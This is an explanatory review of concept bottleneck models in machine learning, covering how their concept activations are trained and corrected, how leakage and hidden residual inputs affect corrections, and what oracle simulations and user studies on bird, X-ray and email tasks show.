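# Should Interpretable Models Be Allowed to Correct Their Own Concept Activations?

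## Concept bottlenecks, corrections and faithful explanations

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts concepts a person can name, such as "bone spur" on a knee X-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then uses those concepts to predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis or the species. Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to answer, which leaves a user with little to inspect. Predicting through concepts dates from at least 2009, in work on recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks, and most later work builds on that version.

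Much of the appeal of concept bottleneck models is that a user can edit the concept values they predict. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that one value and see what grade the model then gives. Researchers have built several programs that make such edits too. Once a program changes a value, the explanation on the screen is no longer what the model computed from the image, and it is not obvious whether the edit makes the explanation better or worse.

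### The two parts and their training

Koh and colleagues write the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one per concept, called concept activations. The label predictor $f$ turns those activations into the answer. In the simplest models, each activation lies between 0 and 1 and is read as a probability, so 0.2 for "irregular margin" means a one-in-five chance that the margin is irregular. Other models pass on the logit, the unbounded score that is converted into a probability. The encoder is usually a large neural network, while the label predictor is often just a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that anyone can read.

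A single number per concept can carry little information, so some models use vectors instead. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives each concept two vectors computed from the image, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for the concept being present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for its being absent. The model also computes a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and passes the mixture $\hat{p}_i\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\hat{c}_i^-$ to the label predictor. The user reads only $\hat{p}_i$, but the label predictor receives the mixed vector, which can carry much more information about the image than whether the concept is present.

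Training needs examples that carry both a label $y$ and concept annotations $c$, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the annotated concepts from the input while $f$ learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts, so the two parts do not meet until the model goes into use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from what $g$ actually outputs, mistakes included. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising

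$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

Here $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept penalties. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept penalties vanish and the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

Joint training adjusts the concept activations partly to improve label accuracy. On CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated visual attributes, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent training and 24.3% with sequential training. An ordinary classifier had an error of 17.5%. The average concept error was about 3% under all three training methods, so the joint model's better species predictions may rely on information in its activations beyond the named attributes.

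### What a correction is

A correction, which most papers call an intervention, replaces some of the activations and runs the label predictor again. If $S$ is the set of concepts to change and $v_i$ is the new value for concept $i$, then

$$\hat{c}_i^{(S)} = \begin{cases} v_i & i \in S \\ \hat{c}_i & i \notin S \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y}' = f\big(\hat{c}^{(S)}\big).$$

The encoder does not run again, so every concept outside $S$ keeps its old value, even if the correction makes that value implausible. For example, setting "red wing" to 1 leaves "black wing" at 0.9. Koh and colleagues avoided the most obvious conflicts by correcting related attributes, such as all the wing colours, together.

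In most experiments $v_i$ is copied from the dataset's annotation, as in the formal definition that Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. This oracle correction simulates a person who is never wrong, but the mechanism also accepts false values. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let ordinary users override any subset of the concepts with their own values.

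Models that pass on something other than a probability need an extra rule for corrections. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to its 95th percentile in the training data for "present" and its 5th percentile for "absent". In a concept embedding model, moving $\hat{p}_i$ from 0.1 to 1 replaces the mixture with the vector $\hat{c}_i^+$ alone. That vector still comes from the image, so any other information it contains remains after the correction. A related design, ProbCBM, instead inserts a fixed, learned vector for "present" or "absent". *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found that these two vectors were nearly identical for concepts the model's detector could not recognise, so correcting those concepts had little benefit.

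A correction also changes only a value inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true degree of swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### The same correction in two models

Suppose a model judges a breast lesion on ultrasound from two concepts, "irregular margin" with activation $a$ and "non-parallel orientation" with activation $b$. The label predictor computes the score $s = 3a + b - 2$, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it to a probability of malignancy. The encoder outputs $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$. A radiologist sees on the scan that the margin is plainly irregular and sets $a$ to 1.

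A second model takes the same two activations and one more input, a residual $z = 0.2$. The network computes this value from the image. The residual isn't tied to a named concept, so training can use it to encode any information that improves predictions. The second model's score is $0.3a + 0.2b + 3z - 2$.

| Score | Change | Score before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
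| $3a + b - 2$ | $a$ from 0.2 to 1 | −0.50 → 1.90 | 0.38 → 0.87 |
| $0.3a + 0.2b + 3z - 2$ | $a$ from 0.2 to 1 | −1.16 → −0.92 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| $0.3a + 0.2b + 3z - 2$ | $z$ from 0.2 to 1 | −1.16 → 1.24 | 0.24 → 0.78 |

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that when a label predictor is linear in the concept probabilities, correcting a concept moves the score by the change in the concept's value times its weight. In both models, the radiologist sees "irregular margin" jump from 0.2 to 1, but the score moves by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in the first and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in the second. In the last row, the probability more than triples although none of the listed concepts change.

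### What "faithful" can mean

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) adopts a common definition of faithfulness as "how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For a concept bottleneck, the paper takes this to require both that the model detects its concepts correctly and that the activations encode nothing else. Other papers use the word for only one of these requirements. It helps to ask separately whether the concept value describes the input (truth), whether the decision depends on it (dependence) and whether a reader can tell where the value came from (origin).

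Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a concept layer as faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task at hand. They also show that random projections, which have no meaning as concepts, can reach competitive accuracy. This is possible because enough random combinations of a network's internal activations preserve the information in them, and a classifier can recover it. A decision could therefore rest entirely on concepts whose displayed names are meaningless.

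A model can predict the label without using its concepts, even when every concept value is correct. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of a linear model with a single unnamed neuron that encodes the label outright. To measure the problem, they run a model once as normal and once with the unnamed channel cut off from the input, and count how often the two answers agree.

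*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in this sense of dependence. Its classifier works from a text caption of the image, and the test adds one concept to the caption to see whether the answer improves. On images from the 20 most often misclassified classes, accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset, so the classifier responds to the caption's words. But the added concept was the top-ranked one for the correct class, a choice that doesn't depend on what the image shows, so the gain is not evidence that the caption became more accurate.

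None of these definitions covers where a concept activation came from. In studies by Bogani and colleagues with 705 participants, the screen showed six concepts as boxes, blue if detected and grey if not. People rely on such displays. When the model misclassified an email as fraudulent or legitimate, participants who saw the concept boxes still classified it correctly 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. But the colours don't show whether the encoder detected a concept, a colleague clicked it or a program switched it on, so designers have to add that information to the display.

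A correction can improve truth, dependence or the answer while damaging one of the others. If the lesion in the first invented model is malignant but its margin is smooth, a program that aims only at the right label could raise $a$ to 1. The probability then rises from 0.38 to 0.87, which is a better answer, and the decision depends on $a$ as much as before. But the stated reason is now false, and the screen does not show the encoder's 0.2. In the second model, the radiologist's correction makes the margin value true, but the screen now presents the margin as a strong reason, while the invisible $z$ still has ten times the margin's weight.

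Real models can also give explanations that match their decisions but misdescribe the input. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its model classified a photograph as a barbershop because of a strong activation for "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. Deleting the concept also corrected the label. Correcting concepts does not always help, however. When *SL-CBM* (2026) replaced predicted concepts with the true ones on CUB, its own model improved, but the two models it was compared with got worse.

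### Leakage, residuals and missing concepts

Replacing a concept's predicted value with the true one can make a model's answer worse. One common reason is leakage, where the predicted value carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards each component for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input. Overwriting a component to correct its concept therefore also changes any other information it holds.

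The formal definitions of leakage use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Leakage between concepts occurs when the representation of concept $i$ gives more information about concept $j$ than the true concept $i$ does, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. Task leakage occurs when the representation gives more information about the label than the true concept does, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. Only the excess counts as leakage. Irregular margins are associated with malignancy, for example, so a representation of them can give some information about malignancy without leakage.

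*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could arise in a clinic. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that a pathologist reads off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts records. Training can then encode some information about metastasis in the activation for tumour grade. When a clinician corrects the grade, they also alter that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

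Ordinary test scores can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a synthetic image set, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, and both scored 1.000 on concept and task accuracy. They then replaced every activation with the true concept value. The first model lost no accuracy, but the second fell 67 percentage points below what the same kind of label predictor reaches when it learns from true concepts. The second model's activations had already been on the right side of one half, so the correction did little more than round them to 0 or 1, and the label predictor had evidently been relying on the information that rounding removed. A model with independent training and strictly binary concepts has no leakage by construction, because its concept values have no decimals that could carry extra information. Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad,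 and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary.

A residual lets the extra information bypass the concepts. A hybrid model computes $f(\hat{c}, z)$ instead of $f(\hat{c})$, and correcting $\hat{c}$ leaves $z$ unchanged. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel may implicitly carry information about the concept the user corrects, so the user cannot cleanly change that concept alone.

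Designers add residuals because their concept sets are incomplete, meaning that the listed concepts do not contain all the information needed to predict the label. Verghese and colleagues write this as $H(Y \mid C) > 0$, meaning that some uncertainty about the label remains even when every listed concept is known. Espinosa Zarlenga's version is $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, meaning that the input holds information about the label that the concepts lack. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, if even a perfect reading of a scan could not settle whether a lesion is malignant, some uncertainty would remain however many visible concepts were listed.

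Heavy use of a residual also doesn't prove that concepts are missing. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of them can compute it, so a linear label predictor has to rely on the residual.

### Who changes the value

Intervenability is the degree to which a model's answers improve as more of its concepts take their true values. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a more general version as the average drop in loss that corrections bring,

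$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \pi}\Big[ L\big(f(\hat{c}),\, y\big) - L\big(f(c'),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the answer is and $\pi$ is the strategy that picks the new values $c'$. A positive number means that corrections help on average, though an average can hide many that hurt.

Most of the trouble comes from how broadly the strategy $\pi$ is defined. Laguna and colleagues allow the new concept values to be either the true ones or what a user believes, and they let $\pi$ use the input, the predicted concepts, the true concepts, the model's answer, or even the correct label. This is sensible as a general definition, but it means that a routine working backwards from the correct label can score as high as a radiologist who studied the scan, or higher.

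So a high score does not settle who or what may change a concept value, or on what evidence. The radiologist has evidence about this lesion's margin. A program that has learned which features tend to occur together relies on evidence about lesions in general, which may not hold for the one on the screen. A program that shifts the values until the label predictor becomes confident relies mainly on evidence about the label predictor.

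## A person overrides a concept: knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested concept corrections on knee X-rays and on the CUB bird photographs, but no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. An oracle supplied every corrected value from the dataset's annotations, as in most later tests, so many of the results reported as "human intervention" measure the effect of replacing a model's predicted concepts with annotations.

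### Ten findings on a knee X-ray

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Their model predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space at a particular place in the knee, and computes a severity grade from 0 to 3. They measured its error as a root mean square, which is roughly the typical difference between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade, with large errors weighted more heavily.

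To decide what to correct first, the researchers took a separate set of X-rays and measured how much the predicted grade improved when the oracle corrected each finding alone. They used that order for every test patient. Correcting the first two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

One radiologist had recorded most of the findings, while two had assigned each grade, with a third settling some disagreements. Koh and colleagues therefore took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require studies with people.

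The annotations may also have made the corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The Initiative recorded most findings only for participants who had clear arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else. Those zeros always belong to knees with the lowest grade, so an oracle that copies them also gives the model a little information about the diagnosis. It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from this.

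The models were about equally accurate before any correction but responded quite differently to it. Sequential and joint training both gave an initial error of 0.418, and independent training gave 0.435. Once the oracle had corrected all ten findings, the independently trained model had the lowest error. Its label predictor had learned from annotated values, which are what the oracle enters, rather than from the encoder's outputs.

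Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight, with $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1. Its activations matched the named findings less well, and entering the true values made its grades slightly worse. In another variant, they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a weighted sum. The error before correction was similar, but corrections reduced it less. They found this surprising and could not explain it. One possibility is that the grade depends on combinations of findings, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

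### Entering "present" on the model's own scale

In the bird models with sequential or joint training, the label predictor receives logits, so the oracle entered the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent". The "absent" correction is the more extreme of the two because the average CUB attribute is present in about one case in ten. If the encoder ranks the birds well, the birds with the attribute have the top tenth of the logits, and the 95th percentile falls in the middle of that group. Correcting the attribute to "present" would therefore lower the logit for about half of the birds that have it. The 5th percentile lies near the bottom of the logits for birds without the attribute.

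Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule partly explained why corrections worked less well in these models. They trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities, so "present" was 1. Before correction, its species error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the earlier joint model, but it improved more when the oracle corrected its concepts. A developer may therefore have to choose between higher accuracy without correction and greater improvement when a person corrects the concepts.

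### Which concept to correct first

CUB models commonly use 112 attributes, more than a person will check for every photograph. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several rules for choosing which concepts to correct. The simplest is to pick the concept whose predicted probability is closest to one half. To halve the species error, the oracle had to correct 43 concepts when they were chosen at random, but only 12 when they were chosen by this rule.

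A more elaborate rule asks how much the answer would move. For concept $i$, with predicted probability $\hat{c}_i$, it computes

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the current prediction, $\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0}$ and $\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The rule weights the two possible changes by how likely the model considers each value.

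The invented breast-lesion model has the score $3a + b - 2$, where "irregular margin" has the value $a = 0.2$ and "non-parallel orientation" has $b = 0.9$. Ranking the concepts by uncertainty alone puts the margin first, with an entropy of 0.72 bits against 0.47. The relative difference is much larger for the expected change in the answer, which is about 0.134 for the margin and 0.009 for the orientation. The orientation could well be wrong, but changing it would hardly affect the diagnosis.

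The second rule must run the label predictor $2k + 2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times for the bird model. This computation is usually minor compared with the expert's time. The rule worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts annotated by dermatologists, although it beat random choice by less there than the best rules did on CUB.

If attributes are grouped, so that one question about wing colour settles every wing-colour attribute, the oracle needs 11 of CUB's 28 groups in random order to halve the error, or 7 if it starts with the most uncertain. Shin and colleagues found that correcting attributes in groups was less effective than correcting the same number separately, since answers within a group overlap. A person may still prefer groups, because naming one colour takes less work than answering a yes-or-no question about each. Sharing a budget of corrections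 across a batch of images also helped, since difficult images could receive more than easy ones.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) object to ranking concepts by overall importance because this doesn't account for how wrong the current values are. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) choose which concepts to check separately for each image. They round the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 and replace the label predictor with a sum of small decision trees. They then use the trees that matter most for the image to suggest combinations of up to three concepts to check.

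On CUB, the trees started out less accurate than a linear label predictor (75.9% against 79.8%) but overtook it after the oracle had corrected three combinations. The advantage was larger on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that puts the birds on different backgrounds at test time. There the trees needed seven combinations to match the linear predictor's accuracy with thirty. Shen and colleagues credit both the choice of concepts and the use of plain 0s and 1s, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of concepts helped by itself.

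They also tried the method on texts, and three doctoral students supplied the concept values. In one restaurant review, the customer praised the food and service but found the music too loud. The model predicted five stars instead of four, partly because it gave a high value to "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees flagged that concept, and correcting it alone fixed the rating. However, the model had misclassified every text in this test, so the test could not detect corrections that make a right prediction wrong.

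The training method matters as much as the order of corrections. Shin and colleagues found that corrections generally helped most after independent training, which matches the X-ray results. On SkinCon, correcting the sequentially and jointly trained models raised their error, whichever rule was used to choose the concepts.

The concepts a model is least sure about may be blurred or out of view, and a person may be no surer about them than the model is. Using an oracle in place of a person hides this practical problem.

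### What the oracle knows about the bird

Correcting every concept reduced the species error to 0% in Shin and colleagues' CUB experiments, but left about 29% error on SkinCon. The perfect score on CUB is largely due to how researchers prepare its labels.

The original annotations are noisy. One crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each image, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, they gave all of them that label. Many later papers do the same. After the vote, all photographs of a species share the same 112 values, which together identify the species, so an oracle that enters them one by one gradually reveals the answer.

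This also changes what the correction means. When the oracle enters "striped breast" for a bird photographed from behind, the value describes how birds of that species usually look. A person would have to know the species already to supply that value, and so would not need the model. The correction improves the model's answer, but the explanation now includes a feature that isn't visible in the photograph.

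Koh and colleagues knew about the problem and used CUB's records of which body parts are visible. In the main text, they say they replaced a concept only if it was visible, but in the appendix, they say they set hidden concepts to 0. These procedures differ because a 0 marks the feature as absent in the label predictor's input.

Shin and colleagues measured the effect of setting concepts not visible in a photograph to zero. They selected photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, so entering 0 for "black wing" counts as evidence against the right species.

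The majority vote also causes problems for unusual birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. After the vote, the label predictor learns that black terns have black underparts, and Shin and colleagues found that it could identify the white ones correctly when the concept value was wrongly set to black. A birdwatcher who correctly entered "white" could push the model away from the right species. Shin and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could harm people, for example if a model used race as a concept to predict occupations.

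Bogani and colleagues avoided these problems in their study of sparrows by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checking the annotations by hand. This is feasible for 20 photographs but laborious for the whole dataset. Standard CUB results can still show that a label predictor responds to its concepts, but they are weak evidence that a person looking at the same photographs could produce the same gain.

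### A control for the concept's meaning

Even a large gain might come from raising a few activations, regardless of which concepts they are named after. Raising them could, for instance, make the model's predictions more decisive. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a test of this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals.

The model chooses a class by comparing the concepts it detects in an image with the concepts it associates with each class name. In the test, a program raised the activation of every concept that the image's labels marked as present. The increase was a multiple of $\delta$, the 90th percentile of the model's positive activations. The researchers also tried replacing all the activations with the labels.

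| Change to the activations | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Add $0.5\delta$ to concepts marked present | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Add $\delta$ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Add $2\delta$ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| Replace all activations with labels | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

The smallest increase worked best. Larger increases fixed more errors but also turned many more right answers wrong, and there were far more right answers than errors to begin with. On CUB, the smallest increase raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, fixing 60.67% of the errors and turning 9.92% of the right answers wrong.

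For the control, the researchers shuffled which concept received each increase. Each image kept the same number of increases and each concept kept its overall frequency, but a label for one concept now raised a different one. Accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet, slightly below the unedited model, and only 53.54% on CUB, so the gain depends on raising the right concepts.

The gain may not have come from a better description of the image. An object detector produced the concept labels, and for each image it searched only for concepts on a language model's list for the true class. A photograph of a goldfish could receive a label such as "orange fins", but not a concept that appeared only on another class's list. The labels therefore contain information about the true class, and shuffling removes that information along with the concepts' meaning.

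A separate experiment in the paper suggests that the hint could raise accuracy substantially. Switching off every concept outside the true class's list, without raising any, lifted accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as large an increase as the headline gain. The main model had learned to treat concepts outside the list as absent. For a version that ignored those concepts during training, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.44% to 80.86%, so the hint does not help every model.

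A better control would run the detector on the full list of concepts for every image, or raise the values of concepts that are on the true class's list but that the detector did not find. If accuracy rose in the second case, the class hint would explain the gain. The paper calls its test human intervention, as *Caption Bottleneck Models* does for a test that takes the added concept from the true class, but a program supplied the values in both tests.

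### People who are wrong or unsure

A person who makes mistakes can undo much of the benefit of correcting concepts. *Measuring What Matters* compared three sources of corrections on a synthetic robot-classification task. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 84.5% without corrections.

| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
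| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The first correction from the expert source raised accuracy by about four points, but later corrections erased more than half of that gain. A plausible reason is that they overwrote values the model already had right. The language model's corrections left accuracy slightly lower than making no corrections. When the corrector is fallible, the choice of when to stop can therefore matter as much as the choice of which concept to correct first.

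Making a model more responsive to corrections doesn't solve this. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose decisions depended more strongly on their named concepts gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. A label predictor can't tell a careful reading from a slip, so any design that gives people real control over the decision also gives their mistakes more influence.

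One response is to let the model decide when to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the predictor for each concept an extra output that means "leave this to the person". The final label has the same option. During training, a wrong value costs 1 whether the model or the person supplied it, and asking the person adds a fixed charge $r$. If $e_m$ is the model's chance of error on this concept and $e_h$ is the person's, asking pays only when

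$$e_m > e_h + r.$$

Suppose a radiologist judges a certain finding correctly 80% of the time and the penalty for consulting them is 0.05. Consulting them is then worthwhile only if the model's chance of error on that finding exceeds 25%. If the model is right 85% of the time, its own value should stand. Unlike choosing the most uncertain concept, this rule also accounts for the person's errors.

The penalty for deferring to a person, $r$, must be set carefully. In an experiment on synthetic data with $r$ below 0.05, the system passed every final decision to the simulated person and reached perfect accuracy only because that person never erred. The method also needs training examples that record how people answered. Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. For CUB, they generated random answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty. For a third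 dataset, they had real human labels for the final class but assumed perfect answers about the concepts.

People can also be unsure whether a concept is present, and an on/off box doesn't let them express that. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let the corrector enter a probability instead. They simulated this on chest X-rays, where the model used 13 annotated observations to predict whether the scan was free of findings, and on images of handwritten digits that the model had to add up.

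When models were trained on definite concept values, even a low level of uncertainty in the corrections considerably reduced the benefit of correcting them, for both ordinary concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models. Training on uncertain concept values recovered some of the benefit, even when the uncertainty in training differed from the corrector's, though too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

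Real uncertainty is harder to turn into numbers. CUB's annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that the numbers assigned to these words affect the model's accuracy. An annotator who marks a wing as "probably" black may also think it could be brown, but the mark doesn't show which alternatives the annotator considered or how much probability each should get. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new annotations for CUB in which people could spread probability over the possible values.

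### Studies with real users

There is little evidence from actual users. Bogani and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of concept-based explanations and found that they generally neglected how well people and models perform together, with only two notable exceptions. In one of those two, participants could not change the concepts. The two studies that Bogani and colleagues ran themselves are much larger.

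The researchers asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items. The model was right on eight of them, so always following it would give 80% accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
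| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On average, people who could change the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them. The three groups with support did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in either study. People who could edit the concepts did only about three points better than the model would have done alone.

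One reason is that about 35% of the people who could change a concept never did. Even when the displayed value disagreed with the annotation, participants changed it only 22% of the time for emails and 33% for sparrows, whereas an oracle would change it every time. They also changed 9% of the email values and 5% of the sparrow values that agreed with the annotation. If a model got one concept in ten wrong, people editing at the sparrow rates would change more right values than wrong ones.

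Editing was associated with better judgements for sparrows but not for emails. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion, people were right 82% of the time when they had changed something and 83% when they had not. For sparrows, whose features are easier to see, the figures were 88% and 79%. After excluding the people who never edited, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of those who saw only the model's answer.

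This last comparison needs caution, because people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since effort may help more when the features are visible. A study that required some participants to review the concepts would be more convincing.

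The other earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), tested lay people and experts. According to Bogani and colleagues, the lay study used a Blackjack task with 13 people per condition. It gave some evidence that changing concepts helps, particularly when the model is less accurate. The expert study tested people trained in dermatology on skin images, which is closer to the intended use. But it had no group that worked without the model and no group that could see the concepts but not change them, so it cannot show whether the corrections helped.

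The experts split their changes almost evenly between fixing errors and adjusting features to see what the model would do. Lay people working with accurate models mostly did the latter. People also made fewer changes as the study went on, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved, though boredom may have played a part.

A changed concept value therefore does not always reflect what a person believes about the image. Someone may switch on "irregular margin" because the margin is irregular, or only to see whether doing so would change the diagnosis. If the interface does not prompt for the reason, later readers cannot tell which was meant, and a system that reuses past corrections could learn from values that nobody believed were correct.

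## A bird classifier with missing concepts and hidden inputs

An oracle that enters all 112 CUB attributes gives the label predictor enough information to identify the species. Few real tasks have such a thorough list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga made the bird task more realistic by keeping only 7 randomly chosen attribute groups out of 28, which left 22 concepts. A classifier that used only these concepts identified the species in 47.61% of photographs. A second classifier that also received 500 unnamed values computed from the image reached 73.31%.

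The gain depends on information that the concept display doesn't show. Espinosa Zarlenga defends this kind of model partly because it still responds well to corrections. The strength of that defence depends on what the model's response to a correction can reveal about its original decision.

### The charge against leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that graded concept values encode information beyond the named concepts. Values of 0.93 and 0.88 for "black wing" both mean that the wing is probably black. But if crows tend to get the first value and blackbirds the second, a label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart. Training the encoder without the labels did not fully solve this problem, and neither did adding unnamed values to absorb the extra information or making the concepts statistically independent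 of one another.

Another problem is where the encoder finds its evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) traced the network's outputs back to its inputs and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* later tested whether changing irrelevant features affected the concept predictions, and in many models it did.

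CUB's majority vote makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Since the labels describe the species, an encoder can predict "black wing" from the shape of the head and be right almost every time. The displayed value would then be correct without being based on the wing.

Parisini and colleagues defined scores for task leakage and for leakage between concepts. As Moreau and colleagues describe them, the task score is the excess information that an activation gives about the label, divided by the label's total uncertainty, $H(y)$. The score for a pair of concepts is the excess information that their activations share, divided by the geometric mean of the activations' entropies.

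Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. If half the species have black wings, the true wing colour supplies one of those bits. An activation that supplies two bits gives one more bit than that, so its task leakage is 1/7.6, or about 0.13. In a news classifier that Moreau and colleagues examined, task leakage was higher for concepts that the model detected poorly, and the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together.

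Both measures assess the named activations, so they could give a score of zero to a model that decides almost entirely from unnamed values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the whole model's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts, and counts any surplus as leakage. In its clothing example, "top" cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so a model that has only that concept but reliably separates the two must be getting information from elsewhere. The paper exempts models with a declared side channel, which can legitimately exceed the predictor's accuracy.

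Almudévar and colleagues propose a stricter bottleneck. During training, they penalise each component of the representation for keeping information irrelevant to its concept. If this works, a person who overwrites a component changes only that concept.

### Why a model might need leakage

Removing all leakage hurts accuracy when the concept list lacks something essential. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of an animal classifier whose concepts do not include "scales", which it needs to identify reptiles. It cannot infer scales from the other concepts, however accurately it detects them. Listing concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

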